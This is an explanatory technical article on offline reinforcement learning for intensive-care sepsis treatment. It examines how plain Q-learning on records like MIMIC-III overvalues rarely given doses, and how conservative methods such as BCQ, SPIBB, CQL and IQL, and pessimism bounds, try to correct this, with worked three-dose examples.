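# Conservative offline reinforcement learning and uncertainty estimates for intensive-care treatment policies

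## Learning treatment policies from intensive-care records, and how plain Q-learning goes wrong

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that derives a decision policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy as it sees the results of its actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, name healthcare among the fields where this can be too expensive or too dangerous. In intensive care, for example, it could mean trying different doses of a blood-pressure drug on critically ill people. But hospitals keep detailed records of what clinicians gave and what happened next, and researchers have tried to extract better treatment policies from them.

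Intensive-care records show outcomes only for the treatments that clinicians chose. When clinicians rarely gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, there are few cases to learn from, and standard algorithms tend to overestimate the value of such doses. Researchers have responded with conservative objectives, which keep the learned policy close to recorded practice, and with uncertainty estimates, which identify where the policy's value estimates are based on little data.

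### From an ICU stay to states, actions and rewards

Much of the work on intensive-care units (ICUs) concerns sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI recommendations, lists the main treatments: antibiotics or antivirals, intravenous (IV) fluids, and vasopressors, which are drugs such as norepinephrine that keep up blood pressure. Too much IV fluid can cause fluid in the lungs and respiratory failure, and studies have linked high vasopressor doses to cardiac events and higher mortality, as Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. Clinicians vary widely in how they dose fluids and vasopressors, so a learning algorithm can compare similar patients who received different treatment.

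The best-known policy learned from intensive-care records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). They built it on MIMIC-III (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), an open-access, anonymised database of 61,532 admissions to the ICUs of a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They tested it on the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which holds more than 3.3 million admissions from 459 ICUs across the United States. A sample of over 200,000 of these stays is freely available as the eICU Collaborative Research Database. After exclusions, they had 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III and 79,073 from eRI. The exclusions were heavy because ICU data are messy. In eRI, they dropped 331 of the 459 ICUs, mostly because drugs and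 fluids were recorded patchily, and found over 10,000 free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions alone.

They divided up to 72 hours of each stay, around the onset of sepsis, into 4-hour steps. For each step they collected 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. They averaged heart rate, added up urine output, and carried the last value forward for a limited time where a measurement was missing. Four hours is coarse for a patient whose blood pressure is falling. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) concede this in their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and call the 4-hour step a first compromise between the data available and the wish to model rapid changes.

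The *state* is the patient's summarised condition in one such step. The AI Clinician has 750 states produced by k-means clustering, which sorts patients' measurements at each step into a chosen number of groups by similarity. Two further states stand for discharge and death. The method assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so how the patient reached it makes no difference (the Markov property). Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded data only partly capture a patient's true physiological state.

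The *action* is the treatment given in one 4-hour step. It combines the total volume of IV fluid and the highest vasopressor dose, each on a scale of five levels. Level 1 means none was given, and levels 2 to 5 are the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave.

| Level | IV fluid over 4 hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min, norepinephrine equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
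| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Five levels of each give 25 possible actions. The top levels have no ceiling, so 600 mL and 3 litres of fluid count as the same action. The actions do not include antibiotics or mechanical ventilation.

The *reward* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. In the AI Clinician, it is +100 at the end of the stay if the patient was alive 90 days after ICU admission and −100 if not, with no rewards at earlier steps. Rewarding good blood pressure every 4 hours would give the algorithm far more feedback, but Komorowski and colleagues decided against it because trials have shown that treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation and still worsen survival. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*,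 kept the 4-hour steps and the 25 actions but based the reward on death in hospital, because they considered the link between an ICU dose and survival at 90 days weak.

Such choices can substantially change the learned policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted MIMIC-III sepsis patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement with the original policy fell to about 14%.

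Using more states leaves less data for each one. The AI Clinician's training set held 13,666 patients with an average of about 14 steps each, or close to 200,000 steps. Its 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 state-action pairs, so there are roughly ten recorded steps per pair on average. Clinicians did not spread their choices evenly, so some pairs have fewer. *Recorded practice*, called the behaviour policy in the technical literature, is the probability that clinicians chose each action in each state. A state-action pair has *support* if it occurs often enough to learn from. An action is *out-of-distribution* if it has little or no support in the state where a policy considers it.

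### Returns, Q-values and the update

A policy should benefit the patient over the whole course of the illness, so the algorithm judges a decision by its *return*, the total reward from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount, γ (gamma). The AI Clinician uses γ = 0.99, so survival 14 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁴, or 87%, of its full reward.

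The *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the patient gets that action now and the policy decides everything afterwards. Anyone who knew the true Q-values of the best policy would have that policy already: in each state, take the action with the highest one. Q-learning is an algorithm for estimating them. It starts from arbitrary values, goes through the recorded steps one at a time, over and over, and after each step changes one estimate:

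Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action the clinician took, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the state 4 hours later. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far a single record moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. When s′ is death or discharge, no action follows, so the target is the final reward alone.

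Except at the last step, the target therefore contains another of the algorithm's own estimates. This is called *bootstrapping*, and it is what makes the method appealing. Suppose one patient received good care early and poor care later, another received the reverse, and both passed through the same state in between. Q-learning can combine the first patient's early care with the second patient's later care into a policy better than either patient's treatment, which simple imitation of clinicians cannot do.

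The Q-learning update takes the state, the treatment, the reward and the next state s′ from the patient's chart, but it sets the next action a′ to whichever action has the highest estimated value in s′. Quite possibly, no clinician ever gave that treatment to a patient in that state.

The AI Clinician used policy iteration, not Q-learning, although Liu and colleagues, among others, describe it as an application of Q-learning. Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action led from each state to each other state and turned the counts into probabilities. They then solved the resulting model by policy iteration, which alternates between computing the values of the current policy and switching every state to its highest-valued action. Q-learning also selects the action with the highest estimated value, so what follows applies to both methods.

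### What the AI Clinician claimed

Komorowski and colleagues' main claim was that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". On the eRI patients, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for recorded practice, on the scale from −100 to +100. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how patients would fare under a new policy. The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Imperial College London, where several of the researchers worked, announced the result under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

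A rough conversion from policy values to death rates shows how large the claim was. Gottesman and colleagues approximate a policy's value by taking the average reward at a given death rate and discounting it over a typical stay. With γ = 0.99 and 14 steps, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of eRI patients who died in hospital. A value of 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. To achieve that, better dosing of two treatments would have to prevent about nine in ten sepsis deaths. By the researchers' own account, attempts to find new sepsis treatments had uniformly failed for ten to fifteen years. The arithmetic is crude, since stays differ in length and so do the two databases, but refining it is unlikely to make the figure plausible.

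In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues said that they had shown a proof of concept and that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They also reported that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and offered this as evidence that the policy keeps to familiar treatments. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians had taken the recommended action at most 5% of the time.

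Results from a small pilot point the same way. In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) showed three intensive-care consultants the records of ten patients and asked what doses they would give and how sure they were. The AI Clinician's vasopressor dose lay outside the range that any of the three would accept at 23% of the decision points, compared with 3% for the doses in the actual records. The sample is too small to settle the question, but one would expect this result from a method that drifts towards unusual treatments. Researchers now also study how such advice affects the people who receive it, as Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) do in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

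### Three doses in one state

An invented example illustrates the drift. Suppose the records hold 500 steps in a single state, where clinicians chose among three doses of a vasopressor. To keep the arithmetic simple, survival scores +1 and death −1, each patient's outcome follows directly from the dose, and there is no discount.

| Dose | Recorded steps | Survived | Died | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
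| A | 380 | 304 | 76 | 0.60 |
| B | 115 | 95 | 20 | 0.65 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |

If Q-learning runs long enough on these records with small enough updates, its estimates converge to the values in the last column. The highest is 1.00, so the learned policy gives dose C to every patient who enters this state. The update does not depend on how many patients are behind each mean, so a dose with five survivors out of five ranks above one with 304 out of 380.

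Now suppose that C is really the worst of the three and that 75% of patients survive on it, which makes its true value 0.50. Five patients in a row would still survive with probability 0.75 to the power of 5, or 24%. So a perfectly ordinary piece of luck, about one chance in four, is enough to turn the worst dose into the recommended one. (Clinicians may also have reserved C for patients who looked stronger in ways that the chart does not show; the example leaves that possibility aside and assumes pure chance.)

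### How one lucky estimate spreads

The estimate for C is unbiased by itself, since over repeated draws of five patients the mean return under C would average the correct 0.50. Taking the maximum introduces the bias. If the figures for A and B are exact, the highest of the three estimates is 1.00 on the 24% of draws in which all five patients survive. On the rest it is B's 0.65, because even four survivors give C only 0.60. The highest estimate therefore averages 0.73, although the best dose in this state is worth 0.65. The average is too high because the maximum ignores C's estimate when it is too low but uses it when it is high enough to exceed B's.

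The effect grows quickly with more rare doses. The AI Clinician has 25 actions per state, and most states will have several that clinicians seldom used. Suppose this state had ten rare doses instead of one, each given to five patients and each with a true survival rate of 75%. There would be a 93% chance that all five patients survived on at least one of those doses, and the highest estimate would average 0.98. The learned value of the state would then contain almost no information about what treatment can achieve there.

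Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states. Consider a state 4 hours earlier, in which clinicians often gave either of two treatments, X and Y, so the data contain many examples of both. X leads to the state with the three doses. Y leads to a different state, whose best action has a reliable value of 0.80, meaning that 90% of patients survive. With γ = 0.99, the update gives X a value of 0.99 and Y a value of 0.79, so the policy picks X. X is actually worth 0.64 if dose B follows, but the policy will give dose C, which lowers the value to about 0.50. Patients end up with a 75% chance of survival instead of 90%. Discounting reduces the error only slightly. An excess of 0.35 is still 0.32 ten steps earlier, provided the treatments in between lead to the same state. Because the first wrong decision occurs in a state with plentiful data, checking the policy only in states with little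 data would miss this kind of error.

A program that could try treatments would soon discover its mistake. It would give C to the next patients, a quarter of them would die, and the estimate would fall towards 0.50. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that such optimism can even be useful in ordinary reinforcement learning, because it leads the program to gather data where it knows least. With a fixed set of records, the program can't gather new data. However many times the algorithm goes through the same five patients, further training only brings the estimate closer to the wrong number.

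Treatments with no records cause a separate problem. Fujimoto and colleagues show that in a table of Q-values, an action that never occurs in some state keeps its arbitrary starting value. Suppose that value is 0 and a group of patients is so ill that 70% die under every recorded treatment. The recorded treatments then all have a mean return of −0.40, so Q-learning prefers a treatment nobody gave, because its value is still 0. Neural networks, which replace the table when states are continuous, estimate missing values by extrapolating from similar cases, and far from the data these estimates can be almost anything.

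Gottesman and colleagues saw this when they ran a standard algorithm on the MIMIC-III sepsis data. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while almost no records showed what happens to people that ill without it. Values computed from a model of the same data were also impossibly high. In their set-up, a value of about 50 meant that no patient dies, but the estimates went as high as 70.

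### Whether more data or better training would cure it

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether small samples could explain all this, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot for which data are easy to generate and a policy's true value is easy to measure. They trained DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on three kinds of fixed data. The first held everything a learning agent had experienced in a million steps, with a lot of random variation added to its actions to cover many situations. The second came from an agent still in training, while another agent learned from the same data without ever acting. The third was a million steps by a fully trained expert.

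In all three cases the agent that could not act did clearly worse than the one that had produced the data. The middle case is the most informative, because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data and differed only in whose choices had generated it. On the expert data, the agent soon moved to actions the expert never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. The records of the sickest ICU patients look rather like that expert data, because they show competent practice with little variety. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the comparison on Atari video games, where the actions are discrete as in the sepsis work, and existing algorithms again fell short of the policy that had produced the data.

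The usual stabilising methods, target networks and double Q-learning, reduce the overestimation only slightly, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025). A target network is a slowly changing copy of the value estimates that keeps the targets from shifting at every update. Double Q-learning chooses the next action with one set of estimates and values it with another, so a lucky error in the first may not recur in the second. It would not correct the error in the three-dose example, because if the five patients on dose C were split into groups of three and two, each group would still have 100% survival. Seven years after the Hopper experiments, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same explanation, that unfamiliar actions have the least certain estimates and their errors accumulate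 through the update.

Plain Q-learning doesn't account for how many patients each estimate is based on. One of two ways to correct this is to keep the policy close to the recorded treatments. For example, a rule that allows only doses given in at least 5% of the recorded steps in a state would exclude dose C, which was given in 1%, and leave A and B. Komorowski and colleagues used a milder rule in the AI Clinician, excluding transitions seen fewer than five times. That rule would have allowed dose C, since exactly five patients received it and all survived.

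The other way is to estimate how uncertain each dose's value is because of limited data, and to penalize the dose for that uncertainty. If true survival under C were only 55%, which corresponds to a value of 0.10, all five patients would still survive one time in twenty. C ranks last by this pessimistic value. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and here more patients on dose C would reduce it.

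Both corrections reject dose C in this example. Staying near the data requires only a description of what clinicians did, but it will reject a rare treatment even if that treatment is better. An uncertainty estimate can in principle allow a rare treatment with strong enough results, but only if the estimate is correct, which is hard to check with five patients.

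## Objectives that hold a policy to recorded treatment

Plain Q-learning recommends dose C because the maximum in its update runs over every action, including those clinicians rarely chose. Conservative objectives change this step by excluding rare actions from the maximum, pulling the policy towards what clinicians did, lowering the estimated value of unusual actions, or avoiding the maximum altogether. In the formulas below, b(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s under recorded practice. In the three-dose example, b is 0.76 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.01 for C.

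Each method has at least one setting for how strongly it constrains the policy to follow recorded treatment. Most of the methods become plain Q-learning at one extreme and behaviour cloning, which is supervised imitation of recorded practice, at the other.

### Excluding rare actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) alongside their Hopper experiments. Its simplest version keeps a table of Q-values and changes only the target in the Q-learning update. In that target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the maximum runs only over actions a′ that occur in the records for s′.

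A treatment that nobody gave in s′ can no longer enter the target, so its arbitrary starting value can't spread. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this update finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs, and that this policy does at least as well as recorded practice from any state in the records. But the proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, so one record is enough to evaluate it. This assumption doesn't hold for patients. Dose C appears five times in the records, so this version of BCQ would allow it and value it at 1.00.

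*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* adapts BCQ to discrete actions and adds a threshold. A network G learns to imitate clinicians and outputs a probability for each action. The policy may choose an action only if

G(a|s) / max G(·|s) > τ

where the denominator is the probability of the commonest action in that state. Among the allowed actions, the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value, and the update uses the same restricted maximum. A threshold of 0 gives back Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, only the commonest action remains.

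With τ = 0.3, BCQ excludes dose C, whose ratio is 0.01/0.76 = 0.013. It narrowly admits B, whose ratio is 0.23/0.76 = 0.303, and then chooses B for its higher value, 0.65. If one of B's 115 patients had received A instead, the ratio would be 114/381 = 0.299, and the policy would give A to everyone. The rule also uses proportions rather than counts, so it would still exclude C if 5,000 patients out of 500,000 had received it and all had survived.

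For continuous doses, Fujimoto and colleagues' BCQ uses a generative model to propose several actions resembling those in the records. A second network may shift each proposal slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value. On their simulated robots, BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or beat the policy behind the data in every task, although behaviour cloning did better when the data came from an expert. On Atari games, discrete BCQ did as well as or better than the policy behind the data when that policy was run without its deliberate random moves, so much of the gain seems to come from filtering out noise. In most episodes, that policy had chosen at random one time in five, which clinicians don't do, so hospital data may offer less to gain from such filtering.

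Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, used a cruder constraint for mechanical ventilation. They divided six ventilator settings into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations, and let the policy choose only among the 1,870 that occur in their data. They argue that algorithms may overestimate the value of combinations absent from the data and select them even with a conservative objective. However, the constraint still lets the policy choose, for any patient, a combination that clinicians used only for one kind of patient.

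### Falling back on recorded practice

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed in 2017, uses counts directly. It starts from recorded practice and changes it only where there are enough data:

- If an action has fewer than N records in a state, the policy keeps the probability that clinicians gave it.
- The rest of the probability goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest Q-value.

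Suppose N is 20. Dose C has 5 records, so it keeps the 1% probability that clinicians gave it, and the remaining 99% goes to B. The update averages over this policy instead of taking the maximum, so the state's value in the target is 0.99 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 1.00 = 0.65, compared with 1.00 under Q-learning. The lucky estimate for C contributes only 0.01 to this value.

With C's true value of 0.50, recorded practice in this state is worth 0.61 and the SPIBB policy is worth 0.65. If N were 200, B would also fall below the limit. B and C would then keep their recorded shares and A would keep the rest, so the policy would match recorded practice exactly.

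SPIBB is the only method here that would distinguish five patients out of 500 from 5,000 out of 500,000, because it relies on counts. Counts are available for a table of 750 states, but a neural network that takes in 48 continuous measurements almost never receives the same state twice. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* left SPIBB out of its comparison for this reason. Approximate counts for such data exist, but they require many design choices.

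### Adding imitation to the policy's objective

A policy can also have two aims at once, a high Q-value and a small distance from the recorded action. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions in which one part estimates Q-values and a separate policy network outputs the action. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise the following average over the records:

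λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here π(s) is the policy's dose, a is the clinician's dose and λ sets the weight of the Q-value. At λ = 0, only the imitation term remains. The only other step is to rescale the state variables to a common range. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets from simulated robots, the method matched much more complex algorithms in less than half the running time.

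TD3+BC allows any dose but penalizes distance from the recorded one. If the estimated value rises with the dose at a constant slope k, the best compromise is λk/2 above the average recorded dose, where λ is the weight on estimated value. This formula doesn't include the number of patients who received doses in that range, so a steep but badly estimated slope moves the policy far from the average recorded dose.

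When clinicians disagree, the squared-distance penalty can also be smallest at a dose that none of them gave. If half of them gave no vasopressor in some state and the other half gave 0.4 µg/kg/min, the dose that minimises the penalty is the average, 0.2 µg/kg/min.

### Lowering the value of unusual actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the Q-values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective. For a single state, the algorithm chooses the Q-values that minimise

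α · [ Σ μ(a) · Q(a) − Σ b(a) · Q(a) ] + ½ · Σ b(a) · ( Q(a) − Q̂(a) )²

Here Q̂(a) is the value that the plain update gives, and α is the penalty weight. The distribution μ puts most of its probability on the actions to be penalised, usually those with the highest current Q-values. The first half of the objective lowers the values of actions drawn from μ and raises the values of actions that clinicians took. The second half keeps the Q-values close to the data.

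In a table, one can solve for the result directly. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

α · ( μ(a) − b(a) ) + b(a) · ( Q(a) − Q̂(a) ) = 0

and dividing by b(a) gives

Q(a) = Q̂(a) − α · ( μ(a)/b(a) − 1 )

An action loses value if μ gives it more probability than clinicians did, and gains value if μ gives it less. The penalty grows with the ratio of μ's probability to the clinicians', so the largest penalties fall on actions to which μ gives high probability but which are rare in the records.

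The usual version of CQL sets μ to the softmax of the Q-values, which gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its value. For the plain values of 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 1.00 for C, the softmax probabilities are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42. Clinicians chose C 1% of the time, so the ratio of its softmax probability to the clinicians' frequency is 42, compared with 1.29 for B and 0.37 for A.

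| Penalty weight α | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Chosen dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 1.000 | C |
| 0.005 | 0.603 | 0.649 | 0.794 | C |
| 0.05 | 0.631 | 0.635 | −1.055 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.726 | 0.592 | −7.221 | A |

When α is below about 0.009, the method still picks the lucky dose. Between about 0.009 and 0.054, it picks B, the best dose. Above that, it picks A because A is the most common dose, even though 115 patients on B did slightly better. At α = 0.2, the value of C is far below −1, the value of certain death. The Q-values of a conservative policy are therefore scores for ranking actions, not forecasts of survival.

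These figures are for a single step, with μ fixed at the softmax of the plain values. In practice the algorithm recomputes μ as the values change. When C's value drops, its share of μ drops too, and more of the penalty moves to B. If the calculation is repeated until the values stop changing, C settles near −0.88 at α = 0.2, and B has the highest value only when α is between about 0.011 and 0.043. At α = 0.05, A is now ahead of B, 0.624 to 0.615. Even in this small example, the recommended dose depends on whether the algorithm recomputes μ, which a clinician would never see.

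The number of patients doesn't appear in the formula, so, as with BCQ, 5 out of 500 and 5,000 out of 500,000 lead to the same penalty at a given α.

On D4RL, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods when a single policy had produced the data, and beat them by wide margins when the data mixed several policies. Hospital data is probably closer to the mixed case, since many clinicians with different habits treat similar patients. However, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random actions in such a mixture rose. An objective that pulls a policy towards average practice also pulls it towards the poor decisions included in that average. On MIMIC-III sepsis data, *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distributional shift in sepsis treatment strategies* reports that CQL produced a policy closer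 to physicians' choices than plain deep Q-learning did.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's estimate of a policy's value is, under certain conditions, no higher than the true value. The estimate differs from the truth in two ways. The penalty lowers it by α times a measure of how far the policy π departs from recorded practice,

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ( π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 )

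which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Chance in the records can raise the estimate, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Both effects accumulate over later steps. The estimate is a lower bound if the penalty outweighs the chance error.

For a policy that always gives dose C, D is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, so the estimated value is 1.00 − 99α. The true value is 0.50, so the estimate falls below it once α exceeds about 0.005. Calculating this threshold requires knowing the true value, which is given in this example.

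The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- μ must equal the policy under evaluation.
- Clinicians must have chosen every action at least occasionally in every recorded state.
- Rewards must be bounded, and averages over the records must approach the true averages at the usual square-root rate. The bound then holds with high probability, not with certainty.
- The Q-values must sit in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and to some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.
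- α must be large enough in every state.

For the full algorithm, in which the policy changes during training, they also require that it change slowly.

The second assumption already fails for the AI Clinician's data if any of its 25 actions is missing from any of its 750 states. The last assumption is also demanding, because α must exceed roughly C · R / ( (1 − γ) · √n · D ), where R is the largest reward, n is the number of records in the state and C is a constant that depends on how variable outcomes are. If R and C are both 1, γ is 0.99 as in the AI Clinician, and the policy always gives dose B in a state with 500 records, α must exceed 1.3. That is more than twenty times the highest α at which CQL still chooses B in the table above, so an α large enough to satisfy the theory would make CQL choose the most common dose instead.

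The lower bound also applies only to the policy as a whole, not to individual actions. At α = 0.2, the estimated value of dose A is 0.726, although its true value is 0.60. A simpler version of CQL, without the term that raises recorded actions, gives a lower bound for every action, but its estimates are even lower. Because D is zero for recorded practice, no α can guarantee a lower bound on the value of that practice.

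Experiments suggest that the bound often holds even where the proof doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues compared each policy's predicted value with its actual return on three Hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were too low on all three, by 7 to 43 points, and the simpler version's were too low by 23 to 157. BEAR, which restricts the policy but doesn't penalise the values, gave predictions that were too high on all three, by 4 to about 1,400 points.

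They also examined Q-values under BEAR, which restricts only the policy. On expert data, some random actions came to have higher Q-values than the expert's own, the gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. Under CQL, the recorded actions generally kept the higher values. These experiments used simulated robots and plentiful data, so they give little indication of how large the errors would be with a few hundred patients.

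### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an action outside the records. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over next actions with a second function V(s), which estimates how good the better recorded actions in a state are. Training has three parts:

1. Fit V(s) by minimising |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u² over the recorded actions, where u = Q(s, a) − V(s) and 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise.
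2. Fit Q(s, a) by minimising ( r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a) )².
3. Fit the policy by imitating recorded actions, each with weight exp( β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ), so that actions with better values count more.

The first part uses the *expectile loss*, which multiplies the squared error by τ when an action's value is above V and by 1 − τ when it is below. This τ is unrelated to BCQ's threshold. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling industrial processes, explains that τ = 0.5 makes V the average value of the recorded actions, and that V approaches the best value among them as τ approaches 1.

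In the three-dose example, V is 0.62 at τ = 0.5 and 0.65 at τ = 0.9, which happens to be the true value of the best dose. At τ = 0.99 it rises to 0.81 because the five lucky patients on C dominate the estimate. IQL therefore protects fully against overvaluing treatments that no patient received, but only partly against overvaluing those that a few received. The partial protection comes from the small share of the records that these treatments make up, and a high τ cancels it.

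The third part has the same weakness. With β = 3, the policy gives A to 72% of patients, B to 25% and C to 3%. The share of patients given C rises to 32% with β = 10 and to 96% with β = 20.

IQL applies the expectile loss to a separate function, V, rather than directly to Q. *PIQL* (2025), which builds on IQL, explains that this separates chance in what happens to the patient from differences between actions. IQL first averages the outcomes for each action, and only then favours the better actions. Of the patients on dose A, 80% survived, which gives an average outcome of 0.60. An expectile with τ = 0.9 over their individual outcomes would instead be 0.95, because it would give each survivor nine times the weight of each patient who died.

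### The argument for pessimism

BCQ, CQL and IQL were designed mostly to work well in practice. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) and Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) gave a more general argument that shows when pessimism succeeds and what it requires of the data. The argument is easiest to follow in a single state.

Suppose each action has an estimated value Q̂(a) and an uncertainty bound Γ(a). The first premise is that the bound is valid, meaning that for every action the true value Q(a) lies within Γ(a) of the estimate. The second is that the policy picks the action with the highest *lower confidence bound*, Q̂(a) − Γ(a). Call that action p, and let c be any other action, such as the best one. Then:

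1. Q(p) is at least Q̂(p) − Γ(p), because the bound is valid.
2. Q̂(p) − Γ(p) is at least Q̂(c) − Γ(c), because the policy chose p over c.
3. Q̂(c) − Γ(c) is at least Q(c) − 2Γ(c), because the bound is valid for c as well.

So the chosen action is worse than c by at most 2Γ(c). This bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty of p, so rare and badly estimated actions can't hurt the policy, however many there are, as long as their bounds are valid. Plain Q-learning lacks this protection because its shortfall also depends on the uncertainty of the action it picks, and it tends to pick the most uncertain ones.

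Over several steps, the loss is at most twice the sum of the uncertainties along the comparison policy's path. The third premise is therefore about coverage. The records must contain the treatments a good policy would choose in the states it would reach, but they need not contain every treatment in every state. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by dividing how often the comparison policy takes an action in a state by how often the records show that action in that state. In the example, the ratio is 1/0.23, or about 4, for a policy that always gives B, and 100 for one that always gives C.

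Recorded practice has a ratio of 1, so the records always cover it. This is why, even when pessimistic methods can't guarantee finding the best policy, they can guarantee that the new policy won't be much worse than recorded practice, though not that it will be better.

The three doses show how weak this guarantee can be. For returns between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives error bounds of 0.16 for A, 0.29 for B and 1.38 for C, which hold together with 95% probability. The lower confidence bounds are 0.44, 0.36 and −0.38, so the pessimistic policy avoids C and gives dose A. This policy is guaranteed to be at most 0.40 worse than recorded practice, which corresponds to 20 percentage points of survival. It is actually 0.01 worse, since A is worth 0.60 and recorded practice 0.61.

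The guarantee depends on the first premise. Suppose a method reports an uncertainty of 0.2 for dose C instead of 1.38. The lower bound for C becomes 0.80, so the policy picks C. But the true value is 0.50, which is below the bound, so step 1 fails and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the method applied its rule correctly. A valid bound must cover all sources of error, including missing information about the patient.

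CQL doesn't use explicit uncertainty estimates, partly because Kumar and colleagues considered the available ones too inaccurate for the purpose. But their theorem requires α to be large enough to cover the chance error, so the user still has to know how large that error might be.

They also prove that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than recorded practice by at most a chance-error term minus the improvement that the policy shows on the records. The chance-error term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The AI Clinician has 25 actions and about 260 training steps per state. With rewards of at most 1 and the theorem's constants also set to 1, the guarantee allows a loss of about 6,000 on a scale where survival and death differ by 2. Such theorems describe how errors change with the amount of data, but they can't be used to certify a particular treatment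 policy.

### Choosing the penalty weight without trials

In a simulator, researchers can easily choose α by training policies with several values, running them all and keeping the best. They chose many of the published settings this way. Fujimoto and Gu object that such tuning contradicts the purpose of offline learning, since nobody can run the candidate policies in the real setting. When they removed CQL's smaller implementation changes, its performance dropped sharply on many tasks. They found no mention of separate validation data in the CQL paper, so they assume that its developers made these changes with the test tasks in mind.

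Published settings also don't transfer well. TD3+BC's official weight on the Q-value is 2.5, where 0 means pure imitation. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which trained simulated robot hands, got better results with 0.2, much closer to imitation. CQL's α is in units of reward, so a value tuned for rewards of ±1 has a different effect with the AI Clinician's rewards of ±100. Kumar and colleagues adjust α automatically for continuous actions but fix it by hand for discrete ones, which most sepsis studies use.

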